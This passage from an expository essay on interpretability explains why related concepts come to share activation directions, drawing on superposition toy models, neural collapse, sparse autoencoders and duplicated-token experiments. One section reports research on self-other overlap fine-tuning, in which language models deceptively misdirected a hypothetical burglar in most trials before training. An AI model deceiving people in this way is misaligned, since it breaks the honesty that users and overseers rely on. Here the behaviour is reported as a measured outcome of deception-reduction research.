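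In a three-layer model trained on these stories with a small learning rate, the cosine similarities between the predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for all 100 epochs (passes through the data). With a learning rate ten times as high, they were still above 0.7 after 100 epochs. By then, the loss had fallen to 5.35 from 8.00, the value for random guessing among 3,000 words.

For Pythia-1.4B, which has MLPs and many heads per layer, the researchers compared tables of similarities between tokens instead. Early in training, these tables closely matched the theory in nearly every layer. The match weakened later, starting with the earlier layers. The cosine between two covariance tables of this kind is never negative, even if they describe unrelated things, so a high value is weaker evidence than it would be for individual vectors. Still, the change over training suggests that the model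 starts with simple associations and then moves beyond them.

### Contexts that occur only once

Comparing contexts by their sets of continuations works only if the contexts occur repeatedly. A context of hundreds of tokens almost never occurs twice, so the training text contains just one continuation for it. Two such contexts share an observed continuation only if they have the same next token. The theory of free vectors therefore predicts that a context followed by "snow" is no closer to one followed by "sleet" than to one followed by "gravel".

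Image classifiers show the same outcome, called neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. If training continues long after a classifier gets every training image right, all images with the same label end up with the same final activation. The activations for different labels end up equally far apart, so cars are as far from trucks as from dogs.

In the collapsed state, the vectors for different labels are as far apart as possible. If K vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine c with each other, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c can't be lower than −1/(K − 1). In the collapsed state, c equals this minimum, which is about −0.14 for eight labels. Since every pair of labels has the same cosine, the excess overlap between related labels is zero.

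Language models evidently learn that some contexts are related. To find out how, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages in which each context has only one continuation. The simplest language has two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels. Each input consists of an ID number, a colour word and a shape word. Given "768, dark red, small circle", for example, the model has to predict the single label "red circle". Each of the 800 examples has a different ID, so no input is repeated. The inputs never contain plain "red" or "circle", only three variants of each.

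After every epoch, they compared the table of inner products between final activations with two hypothetical tables. The semantic table counts the attributes that two examples share, while the label-only table records whether their labels are identical:

| Pair of examples | Semantic table | Label-only table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle and red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle and red square | 1 | 0 |
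| Red circle and blue square | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, the activations matched the semantic table, with correlations close to 1 in some models. This match later weakened, and by epoch 10,000 the activations were closer to the label-only table. Both phases were clearest in the largest models. These had 64 dimensions for eight labels, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early overlap between red circles and red squares.

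The correlations need careful interpretation because the two hypothetical tables resemble each other. With eight equally common labels, the tables have a correlation of 0.71, so even completely collapsed activations would seem to match the semantic table fairly well. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. Early in training, pairs that shared an attribute were more similar than pairs that didn't, and this difference also shrank later.

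### Why related contexts overlap first

Training can't move one context's activation in isolation, because it changes weights that other contexts also use. *Structure Before Collapse* shows this effect in a simple model that adds up the vectors of a context's tokens and rescales the sum to length 1. As a further simplification, all red examples contain the same "red" token.

In the first training step, every example pulls the vectors of its own tokens towards its label. A red square therefore pulls the "red" vector towards "red square", which also moves all the red circles in that direction. Each example moves in proportion to the number of tokens it shares with the one doing the pulling. For a red circle, the pull towards "red circle" has a weight of 2, the pulls towards the four labels with one shared attribute each have a weight of 1, and the remaining three have a weight of 0. (The unique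 IDs add very little if there are 100 examples per label.)

From these weights we can calculate the cosines between the first changes to the activations, and compare them with the collapsed state:

| Pair | After the first step | Collapsed state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle and red square | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue circle | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Red circle and blue square | −0.71 | −0.14 |

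Colour has a larger effect than shape because half of all examples share a colour, and only a quarter share a shape. Later, the model can reduce its loss further only by separating labels that still overlap. Zhao and colleagues proved that if training reaches the lowest possible loss in this model, the activations depend only on the labels. Without the rescaling to length 1, the semantic overlap would remain.

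The data and the architecture are the same at epoch 30 and epoch 10,000, and the arrangement with the lowest loss has no excess overlap. The early overlap must therefore come from the path that training takes. The data still determine what overlaps. "Dark red" and "light red" occur with the same labels, so the counts for individual words reflect the colour categories even if whole contexts never repeat. The architecture contributes by using the same weights for every context. Theories that treat contexts as free vectors leave out this sharing, which is why contexts that occur only once look puzzling in them.

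Two more complex languages gave similar results. In one, the classes of the subject and verb together determine the object, and some classes are much more common than others. Here some overlap between different labels remained at the end. In the other, the relevant word depends on the sentence's tree structure, and models with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept much of their semantic overlap. In the colour-shape language, earlier layers could keep overlap that the final layer had lost, so the final layer isn't representative of the whole network.

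It is unclear how far large language models go towards collapse. The toy models saw the same examples thousands of times and made one prediction per example, whereas a language model typically sees most of its text once or a few times and predicts every token. The first few tokens of a text also form short contexts that recur with different continuations. The model may learn similarities from these and apply them to longer contexts. The toy languages exclude this by design. Real vocabularies are also usually larger than the number of dimensions, so a model can't keep all labels equally far apart. I suspect most language models stop well before the late phase, but checking this would require experiments with fresh data at every step.

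### Features learned first take up more space

Learning order can affect overlap even after a model has learned everything it needs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small MLPs to output two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks eventually got both right every time, but the easy feature explained much more of the variance in their final activations. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

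This affects cosines. Suppose the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance and the hard one for 10%, and that the activations average zero. Two inputs that share only the easy feature have a cosine of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while two that share only the hard feature have a cosine of −0.8. The first pair therefore looks closely related and the second looks opposite, even though both features matter equally for the output.

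To separate the effects of difficulty and learning order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The gap disappeared only when they also counted the variance due to every combination of the four inputs behind the hard feature. A network can compute such a feature from intermediate steps in several ways, and it may represent those steps more strongly than the result. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, draws the same distinction between linear features, which have essentially one natural representation, and nonlinear features, which can have several that are not equivalent.

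A feature present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. In transformers that classified sequences of letters, simpler features and those that appeared earlier in the model's output generally explained more variance just before the output.

The bias isn't universal. In transformers that processed nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder (the part that reads the input), although a simpler feature dominated near the output. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster. Lampinen and colleagues trained their models to report chosen features, so the size of the effect in ordinary next-token training is uncertain. If the effect is similar there, broad and frequent distinctions would contribute more to the cosine similarity between two words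 than rare ones that are just as useful for prediction.

### Overlap as a training target

Next-token training produces overlap only as a by-product, but researchers can also train for it directly. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to make language models less deceptive by fine-tuning them so that their activations for "you" and for another person became more alike. They call this self-other overlap fine-tuning. The idea comes from research on empathy, which has found overlapping brain activity when people think about themselves and others.

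The training uses pairs of short prompts that differ only in the person they mention. In one prompt, you want to steal an item and are asked which room you would suggest to yourself. The other replaces "you" with Bob. Training reduces the average squared difference between one attention layer's outputs for the two prompts, without using any correct answers.

The test was a longer scenario in which a burglar, Bob, asks the model where a valuable object is. Pointing Bob to the room with the cheap object counted as deceptive. Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference, but the fine-tuning did:

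| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% |

The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When Bob had seen the object in a different place, they correctly identified, in at least 95% of cases, where he would think it was. The results carried over to a treasure hunt for the two larger models, whose deceptive answers fell to zero, but Mistral still gave deceptive answers in 99.7% of cases.

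Averaged over all MLP layers, the squared difference between self and other activations fell from 0.107 to 0.078 in Mistral and from 0.593 to 0.315 in CalmeRys. In Gemma, it did not change in the MLP layers but fell in the attention layers. The squared difference also shrinks if both activation vectors get shorter, or if the model's activations for all prompts become more alike, so these figures don't establish an increase in excess overlap. One would need to compare the changes with those for unrelated pairs of prompts.

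It is also unclear whether the overlap caused the honesty. Steven Byrnes argued on LessWrong that the result was unsurprising, because a model trained to treat the two questions alike would give the obvious answer to both. Vaiana, who co-wrote the study, replied that the training pulls both activations towards each other and includes no information about the rooms, so one might have expected an even mix of answers. But Vaiana agreed that the study had not shown robust generalisation or compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning. In toy scenarios, the team had reduced the difference between the activations to almost zero in models that could still tell self from other. Overlap in the activations that the penalty covers therefore doesn't guarantee that the model treats the two cases alike.

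A later study did include such comparisons. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VALCON*, adapted the penalty to two roles of one model, which first writes an example that follows or breaks a stated principle and later judges it without knowing its origin. They measured accuracy on examples that break a principle, and compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with a version of the same weighted training that left out the overlap penalty:

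| Model | Gain over ordinary fine-tuning | Gain over the same training without the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.1 points | 19.4 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 points | 3.4 points |

For Qwen3-1.7B, almost all of the improvement came from the other changes to the training. The penalty seems to have helped the other two models, though the figure for Qwen3-0.6B is large in large part because the weighted training worked so badly without the penalty. Different activations in the two roles may also be a minor cause of the inconsistency that the method is meant to fix. The researchers audited 200 cases in which a model's judgement contradicted its intended label. They found that 82% arose because the model had not written the kind of example it was asked for, and only 15% because it misjudged a suitable one.

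## Does a shortage of dimensions make related concepts share directions?

A language model probably has to use superposition, because the properties of text that help to predict the next token are likely to far outnumber the dimensions of its residual stream. This shortage of dimensions implies that some directions overlap, but not which ones, so it can't by itself explain the overlap between "January" and "February". The first experiments on superposition even suggest that related concepts should be among the last to share directions.

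### Features that rarely occur together

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the shortage in a very small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The input x lists the strengths of n features. The network compresses it into m dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx  and  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. The network writes the feature along wᵢ and reads it back by taking the inner product with the same vector, adding a bias and applying ReLU. In the basic experiments, the features vary independently, and each is zero on some inputs and has a random strength between 0 and 1 on the rest. A feature is sparse if it is rarely nonzero.

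A network with one dimension for two equally important features could store the first and ignore the second, or store both with the directions 1 and −1. With opposite directions, an input that has only the first feature, at strength 0.7, gives the hidden value h = 0.7. The outputs are ReLU(0.7) = 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0, which are both correct. Errors occur only when both features are active. At strengths 0.7 and 0.5, h is 0.2 and the outputs are 0.2 and 0.

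If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, both are active on one input in 400. The average squared error is then about 0.0008 with opposite directions, compared with 0.016 if the network ignores one feature and always outputs its average. If both features are always active, ignoring one is better, with an error of 0.08 compared with 0.33 for opposite directions. With dense features, the trained networks likewise gave perpendicular directions to the most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in other shapes, such as triangles and pentagons.

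These shapes arise because ReLU treats positive and negative interference differently. When only feature i is active, the readout for feature j receives wᵢ·wⱼ times the strength of feature i. ReLU removes this interference if it is negative, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive values too. A large positive inner product produces a false reading that is much harder to remove. Uncorrelated features therefore spread out. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to the Thomson problem of finding how points that repel each other settle on a sphere.

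A shortage of dimensions forces surprisingly little overlap. Shi and colleagues review several lower bounds, and a simple one follows from the Gram matrix. For n directions of length 1, the diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n. In m dimensions, at most m of them are nonzero. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal n/m, and is then n²/m. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

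average squared cosine ≥ (n − m) / [m(n − 1)]

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum average squared cosine between feature directions is 0.0009, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.03. A million features would raise that cosine only to 0.032. Randomly chosen directions overlap about this much, so a cosine of 0.5 between the directions of two related features needs another explanation.

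### Features that occur together

Sharing dimensions does little harm if two features are never active at the same time. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". The two topics almost never appear in the same text, so a model can use the same dimensions for both and tell them apart from context. The paper calls this incidental interference. Structural interference, by contrast, occurs when concepts such as the days of the week share dimensions because of how they relate to each other.

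By the same reasoning, features that often occur together should have separate directions, since they would often interfere if they overlapped. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sets of features that were always active on the same inputs, but at independent strengths. When the model had enough dimensions, training made the features within a set nearly perpendicular and let features from different sets overlap. This is the opposite of what we see for January and February, whose directions overlap.

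When dimensions were scarcer, the pattern reversed, and correlated features moved as close together as possible. When dimensions were scarcer still, the features merged into one direction that represented only their sum. In one test, three correlated pairs in two dimensions formed a hexagon when the features were very sparse, with the members of each pair 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5). As the features became more frequent, each pair collapsed into a single direction.

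A severe shortage of dimensions can make related features overlap more than unrelated ones, even in the original toy model. But the network loses information by merging them, because their strengths vary independently. In real text, correlations between features can make overlap useful.

### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, start by splitting the network's output for feature i into the feature's own signal and the interference from all the others:

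output = ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), with the sum over all j other than i

If the other features are unrelated to feature i, the sum is noise. If they tend to be active whenever feature i is, the sum can supply part of the correct answer.

In the simplest case, two features always have the same strength f. The network can store both in one dimension by setting their weights, w₁ and w₂, to 1/√2 (about 0.71). Then |w₁|² and w₁·w₂ are both 0.5, so the output for the first feature is 0.5f + 0.5f = f, with half coming from the feature itself and half from interference by the second. The directions have a cosine of 1, and the network reproduces both features perfectly.

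This generalises to any number of features that vary together in at most m independent patterns. A linear network, without the ReLU, can then reconstruct them all exactly. Once the averages are subtracted, the interference on feature i equals (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ, which is exactly the part missing from its own signal. The best directions come from the top eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, much as word2vec's vectors come from those of M*. Real text fits a few patterns only approximately, so some harmful interference remains. A network can remove part of it with a ReLU and a negative bias while still using the correlations between features.

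Prieto and colleagues tested how the choice depends on width. They used 12 features with circular correlations, like those of the months, and trained autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Arrangement with a ReLU |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 6 | A circle that follows the correlations |
| 6 to 10 | Opposite pairs |
| 12 | Perpendicular directions |

Neighbouring features on the circle have a cosine of 0.87, as in the circle of months. Six dimensions are enough to give each opposite pair its own axis. Each feature then has a cosine of −1 with its partner and 0 with all the others, and the ReLU removes the interference between partners. The linear network still arranged the features in a circle at widths where the ReLU network no longer did. So although the correlations in the data were the same throughout, they produced overlap between neighbouring features only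 when the network had very few dimensions or could not filter out interference.

### Ten thousand words in 200 dimensions

The features in Prieto and colleagues' main experiment were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each of the 1.6 million training examples covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only which of these words appeared there, a representation called a bag of words. The researchers trained a ReLU autoencoder to compress each example and then reconstruct it.

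With 200 dimensions, the directions for related words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but they came back when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights commonly used in training language models. The evidence for the clusters comes from UMAP plots, which draw high-dimensional points on a flat surface. These plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so they show whether the clustering got stronger or weaker more reliably than they show by how much.

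Weight decay favours overlap between correlated features even where there is room to separate them, because the overlapping arrangement needs smaller weights. A network that relies on the ReLU to filter interference needs |wᵢ|² to be about 1 for each feature, so that the feature's own signal comes through at full strength. For all 10,000 words, the squared weights would add up to about 10,000. If the network instead reconstructs the words from 800 shared patterns, the total is only 800. In the two-feature example, the total is 2 for perpendicular directions and 1 for the shared direction.

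A network can use this overlap to reconstruct words that are too rare to get dimensions of their own, such as "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The network recovered almost nothing when given only the word "Beatles", but with real passages it explained more than half of the variance in whether each of these words appeared. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. When similar passages did not contain "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed the false reading.

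The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December". A linear readout recovered the months with 98% of their variance explained, even though no two of them were perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. In the 800-dimensional network, 522 of the most frequent words passed their test for it, while 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. This count is weak evidence for helpful interference, because the definition requires only that a word's direction is not exactly perpendicular to all others. A frequent word with a dimension almost to itself also qualifies.

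Adding dimensions affects some groups of related words sooner than others. As the network got wider, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular while those for the Roman numerals I to X still formed an ordered pattern. How many dimensions are enough therefore depends on the concept, and probably on how often its words appear.

A harder problem in applying these results to transformers is deciding what the features are. The bag-of-words experiment used features like "this passage mentions January" and "this passage mentions February", which are positively correlated. Features like "the current word is January" and "the current word is February" can never both be true, and Elhage and colleagues found that features which exclude each other tend to get directions with negative inner products. A transformer may represent both kinds of feature at the same position, so the toy models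 don't give a single prediction for the cosine between two months.

### Width, weight decay and data

The number of dimensions is part of the architecture, but whether a shortage of them makes related words share directions depends on the data. If all features were equally common, equally important and independent, a shortage would make "January" no more likely to overlap with "February" than with "gravel", and which pairs overlapped would depend on the random starting weights. Correlations in the text make some pairs better candidates for sharing directions than others.

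Weight decay, which is part of the training process, changed the overlap in the bag-of-words experiment while the data and width stayed the same. In the 12-feature test, changing only the width also changed the overlap. Even when features are correlated, a ReLU autoencoder with plenty of dimensions and no weight decay can learn perpendicular directions for them.

Related concepts can also overlap without a shortage of dimensions, as red circles and red squares did early in training in the colour-shape language. Prieto and colleagues give another example, in which the task requires the overlap. They trained a small network on 1,000 US cities to predict the compass direction from one city to another. Each pair of cities occurred at most once, so no two cities were correlated in the data.

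The network learned the cities' coordinates anyway. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the others. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions and replaced the rest of each embedding with its average, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinate directions instead reduced it to 22%. Nearby cities get similar values along these directions because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to solve the task, not because the network lacks dimensions. Activations for similar dates, sizes and other quantities in text could overlap for the same reason.

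### Neighbouring features in sparse autoencoders

The evidence on how features are arranged in trained language models comes largely from SAEs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In both cases, features with related meanings tended to lie close together instead of spreading out. Prieto and colleagues suggest that helpful interference explains this.

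Some of this closeness comes from the dictionary used to find the features. A larger dictionary often has several similar features where a smaller dictionary has only one. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose can split into one for "the" in topology and abstract algebra and another for "the" in complex analysis.

The sparsity penalty used to train SAEs can by itself make related features share directions. Suppose a model has three perpendicular feature directions of length 1: a "month" direction c, and two directions a and b for finer details. One group of inputs has the activation c + 0.3a, and another has c + 0.3b. An SAE could learn c, a and b, and use two of them for each input, with strengths that add up to 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. But the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues are trained with a penalty proportional to this sum. The penalty is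 lower if the SAE learns one direction for c + 0.3a and another for c + 0.3b, because each input then needs only one feature, with a strength of √1.09 ≈ 1.04. The two learned features would have a cosine of 1/1.09 ≈ 0.92, although the model's own feature directions are all perpendicular.

In this example, the two activations have a cosine of 0.92 whether we describe them with the model's features or the SAE's. In the model, this similarity comes from a feature that both inputs share, but the SAE represents it as overlap between two different features. Near-duplicate SAE features are therefore good evidence that related inputs have similar activations, but weak evidence that superposition is the reason.

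The share of the closeness that comes from splitting varies with the size of the dictionary. If a small dictionary covers a whole cluster with one feature, the cluster in the larger dictionary may well be mostly a product of splitting. A cluster whose members are already separate in a small dictionary is harder to explain by splitting. Even then, the exact angles may be unreliable. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

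A list of features can also hide relationships that don't produce high cosines. Ivanov and colleagues imagine a model that represents "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" as opposite directions on a perpendicular axis. The related concepts share dimensions, but their cosines are −0.5 within the triangle and −1 between "heads" and "tails", while unrelated concepts have a cosine of 0. Measured by cosine, the excess overlap of related concepts over unrelated ones would be negative, even though the model groups the concepts correctly.

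These accounts also assume that a direction stands for one feature. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single steering vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. Two other vectors each worked for their own task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated one. If a direction's effect can change this much with the vector's length, we can't tell how strongly two concepts interfere in practice from the angle between their directions. The cosine between two activations is still well defined, but it is harder to interpret as a sum of contributions from separate features.

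### Single neurons

Researchers originally proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation and that most neurons are understandable.

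Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

Cammarata's comparison of InceptionV1 versions across a 300-fold range of sizes is more direct evidence on the effect of a shortage. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had neurons for specific cars. The smaller networks did not combine unrelated things. If this holds for language models, a lack of neurons makes related concepts share them because the network distinguishes fewer concepts.

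A calculation by Bricken and colleagues helps show why training would favour this. They consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron responds only to A, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Sharing the neuron gives a lower loss, even though a single neuron leaves no room for superposition.

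In that example, any two contexts can share the neuron equally well, but if some contexts are related, the loss is lower when those share it. Suppose the next token is equally likely to be "snow" or "rain" after A and B, and equally likely to be "gravel" or "sand" after C and D. A neuron that responds to A and B gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, which is the lowest possible because every context has two equally likely next tokens. A neuron that responds to A and C gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.39, which is no better than having no neuron.

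Other studies support the view that neurons are useful units, with some qualifications. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

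One neuron in a Llama model pushes it towards predicting "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if we examine only its inputs, which have little to do with each other, but its output is the same in both contexts. Two unrelated contexts can therefore share a neuron because they call for the same next token.

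In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs on each pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some were polysemantic.

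inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into groups. These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. They do show that a token's representation involves a very large number of neurons, which leaves plenty of opportunity for two tokens to share some.

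### Why clean neurons still give overlapping activations

A neuron can have a single clear meaning and still contribute to overlap. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The MLP therefore adds a sum of these scaled vectors, and two such sums can overlap for the same two reasons as sums of feature directions.

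"January" and "February" may overlap because both activate a neuron that responds only to months. They can also overlap without sharing a neuron. If one neuron responds only to "January" and another only to "February", but both neurons make "snow" and "winter" more likely, their output vectors might have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If no other neurons are active, the vectors the MLP adds to the residual stream for the two words have the same cosine similarity.

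A transformer's MLP neurons have far too many output vectors for all of them to be perpendicular. With four neurons per dimension in each MLP, a model with 32 layers has 128 output vectors for every dimension of the residual stream. This is one reason Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs much more compression than the neurons do, and Linsefors argues that superposition in both would cause too much interference.

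Even with 128 vectors per dimension in a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the bound from the Gram matrix requires a typical cosine of only 0.016. If the output vectors of a "January" neuron and a "February" neuron had a cosine of 0.6, nearly all of that overlap would have to come from how the two neurons contribute to the model's predictions.

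## Can words that share no surface form come to overlap?

If "January" and "February" have overlapping activations because they are used similarly, two symbols used identically should overlap even more. Natural language doesn't allow a clean test, because no two words are used identically and many related words share letters. Researchers have therefore built artificial pairs by duplicating individual tokens or cloning a whole language.

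### Two copies of every token

In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave each of the 16,000 tokens in a vocabulary a duplicate with its own random starting vector. Each time a token occurred in the training text, they picked one of its two copies at random. For example, one sentence might contain January₁ and snow₂, and the next January₂ and snow₂. A language model receives token numbers, not letters, so it can connect the two copies only through how they are used.

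The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 1.2 billion tokens from books. The copies' input embeddings started almost perpendicular and ended with an average cosine of about 0.8. Some of this could be common overlap, but at least half is probably excess overlap. In a model with the ordinary vocabulary, even pairs such as "now" and "Now" had an average cosine of only about 0.4, and unrelated tokens are unlikely to be more similar than that.

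Word2vec, trained on the same text, aligned the copies even more closely. This fits the theory that derives word2vec's vectors from co-occurrence counts. When "January" is split into two copies, each copy appears near "snow" half as often as the original word did, and half as often overall. The ratio Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ stays the same, so both copies have the same PMI with every other token.

### Why the copies converge

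Replacing January₁ with January₂ never changes which words are likely to come next, so a perfect transformer could use one vector for both without predicting any worse. This doesn't explain why training brings together two vectors that start out different.

The copies probably come to overlap because they get similar gradients. They occur in the same mix of contexts, and the layers apply the same weights to both. A vector that lowers the loss for January₁ would lower it just as much for January₂, so training pushes both towards the same place.

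A simple model also explains why the cosine was higher for frequent tokens. Suppose each occurrence moves a copy's vector 1% of the way towards a fixed target, and that the two starting vectors and the target have length 1 and are perpendicular. After n occurrences, a fraction a = 0.99ⁿ of each starting vector remains, and the cosine between the copies is

(1 − a)² / [a² + (1 − a)²]

This is 0.01 after 10 occurrences of each copy, 0.75 after 100 and 0.98 after 200. In a real network, the target moves as the other weights change, but rare tokens still get fewer updates to move them from their starting points. When Schäfer and colleagues made one copy rarer than the other, the cosine depended mainly on how often the rarer copy occurred.

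### What the model carries over between copies

The alignment is incomplete, and this has a cost. To compare the models fairly, the researchers added up the probabilities of the two copies, so that the model lost nothing by failing to guess which copy came next. It then predicted text about as well as a normal model trained on 85% of the data:

| Vocabulary | Training data | Perplexity (lower is better) |
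| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | All | 21.9 |
| Normal | 85% | 22.6 |
| Duplicated | All | 22.7 |
| Normal | 50% | 25.3 |

Each copy occurs only half as often as the original token. If the model had learned about the two copies separately, we would expect it to do no better than a normal model trained on half the data. It did much better, so most of what it learned from one copy also helped with the other.

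The layers after the embeddings also process the copies alike. The researchers fine-tuned the model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, using only the first copy of each token and keeping the embeddings fixed. The model scored 71% whether the test inputs used first copies or second copies.

Natural near-duplicates are less interchangeable. When Schäfer and colleagues merged pairs such as "now" and "Now", or "individual" and "individuals", the models performed as if they had been trained on 5 to 10% less data. In a sample of 100 pairs that differed only in a leading space, 53 had closely similar meanings. For example, "he" is a pronoun on its own but a fragment in "breathe". The cosine of 0.4 for natural pairs therefore partly reflects real differences in use.

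### Copies that never meet

Choosing a copy separately for each token gives January₁ and January₂ many neighbours in common, since both appear next to snow₁. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, removed these common neighbours. They chose once for each sequence, so that a text consisted entirely of first copies or entirely of second copies. The result is two "cloned languages" with identical grammar and meanings but no common tokens. The model had the same size as before and trained on the same amount of text, but the embeddings behaved very differently:

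| How the researchers chose copies | Average cosine between copies |
| --- | --- |
| Separately for each token, 50% each | About 0.8 |
| Once per sequence, 50% each | 0.02 |
| Once per sequence, 90% and 10% | 0.28 |

With an even split, the model even predicted each clone slightly worse than a model trained on that clone's half of the data alone.

Having the same use is not enough to make two words' vectors overlap if their languages match only after every token is renamed. January₁ appears with snow₁, and January₂ with snow₂. These contexts make the two January vectors similar only if the snow vectors are already similar, but the snow vectors depend on the January vectors in the same way. In word2vec, nothing connects the two sets of tokens.

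In a transformer, the shared layers can connect the two languages. If one language dominates, the layers first adapt to it, and training can then lower the loss on the rarer language quickly by moving its token embeddings to where the layers already work well. Two measurements support this explanation. The gradients for matching texts in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with the 90/10 split, compared with 0.07 with the even split. In word2vec, which has no layers to share, the uneven split did not improve the alignment.

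An uneven split of the training data may help only with cloned languages. Schäfer and colleagues found that the activations for English texts and their French translations were no more similar when one language dominated the training data.

### Cloned languages in BERT

Earlier studies of BERT had found that cloned languages could align even when the model was trained on equal amounts of each. These studies tried to explain why multilingual BERT, after fine-tuning on a task in English, can often do the same task in other languages. The model had learned to fill in missing words in 104 languages without any translations. One explanation was that tokens common to several languages, such as numbers and names, cause the rest of the vocabulary to align.

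K, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by shifting the code of every character in English text by a large constant. The resulting "Fake-English" has the statistics of English but shares no characters with any other language. They trained each BERT model on a pair of languages, fine-tuned it on the English or Fake-English in the pair, and tested it on the other language. The task, XNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy.

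| Tested on | Accuracy with English | Accuracy with Fake-English | Fake-English, fully shuffled words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
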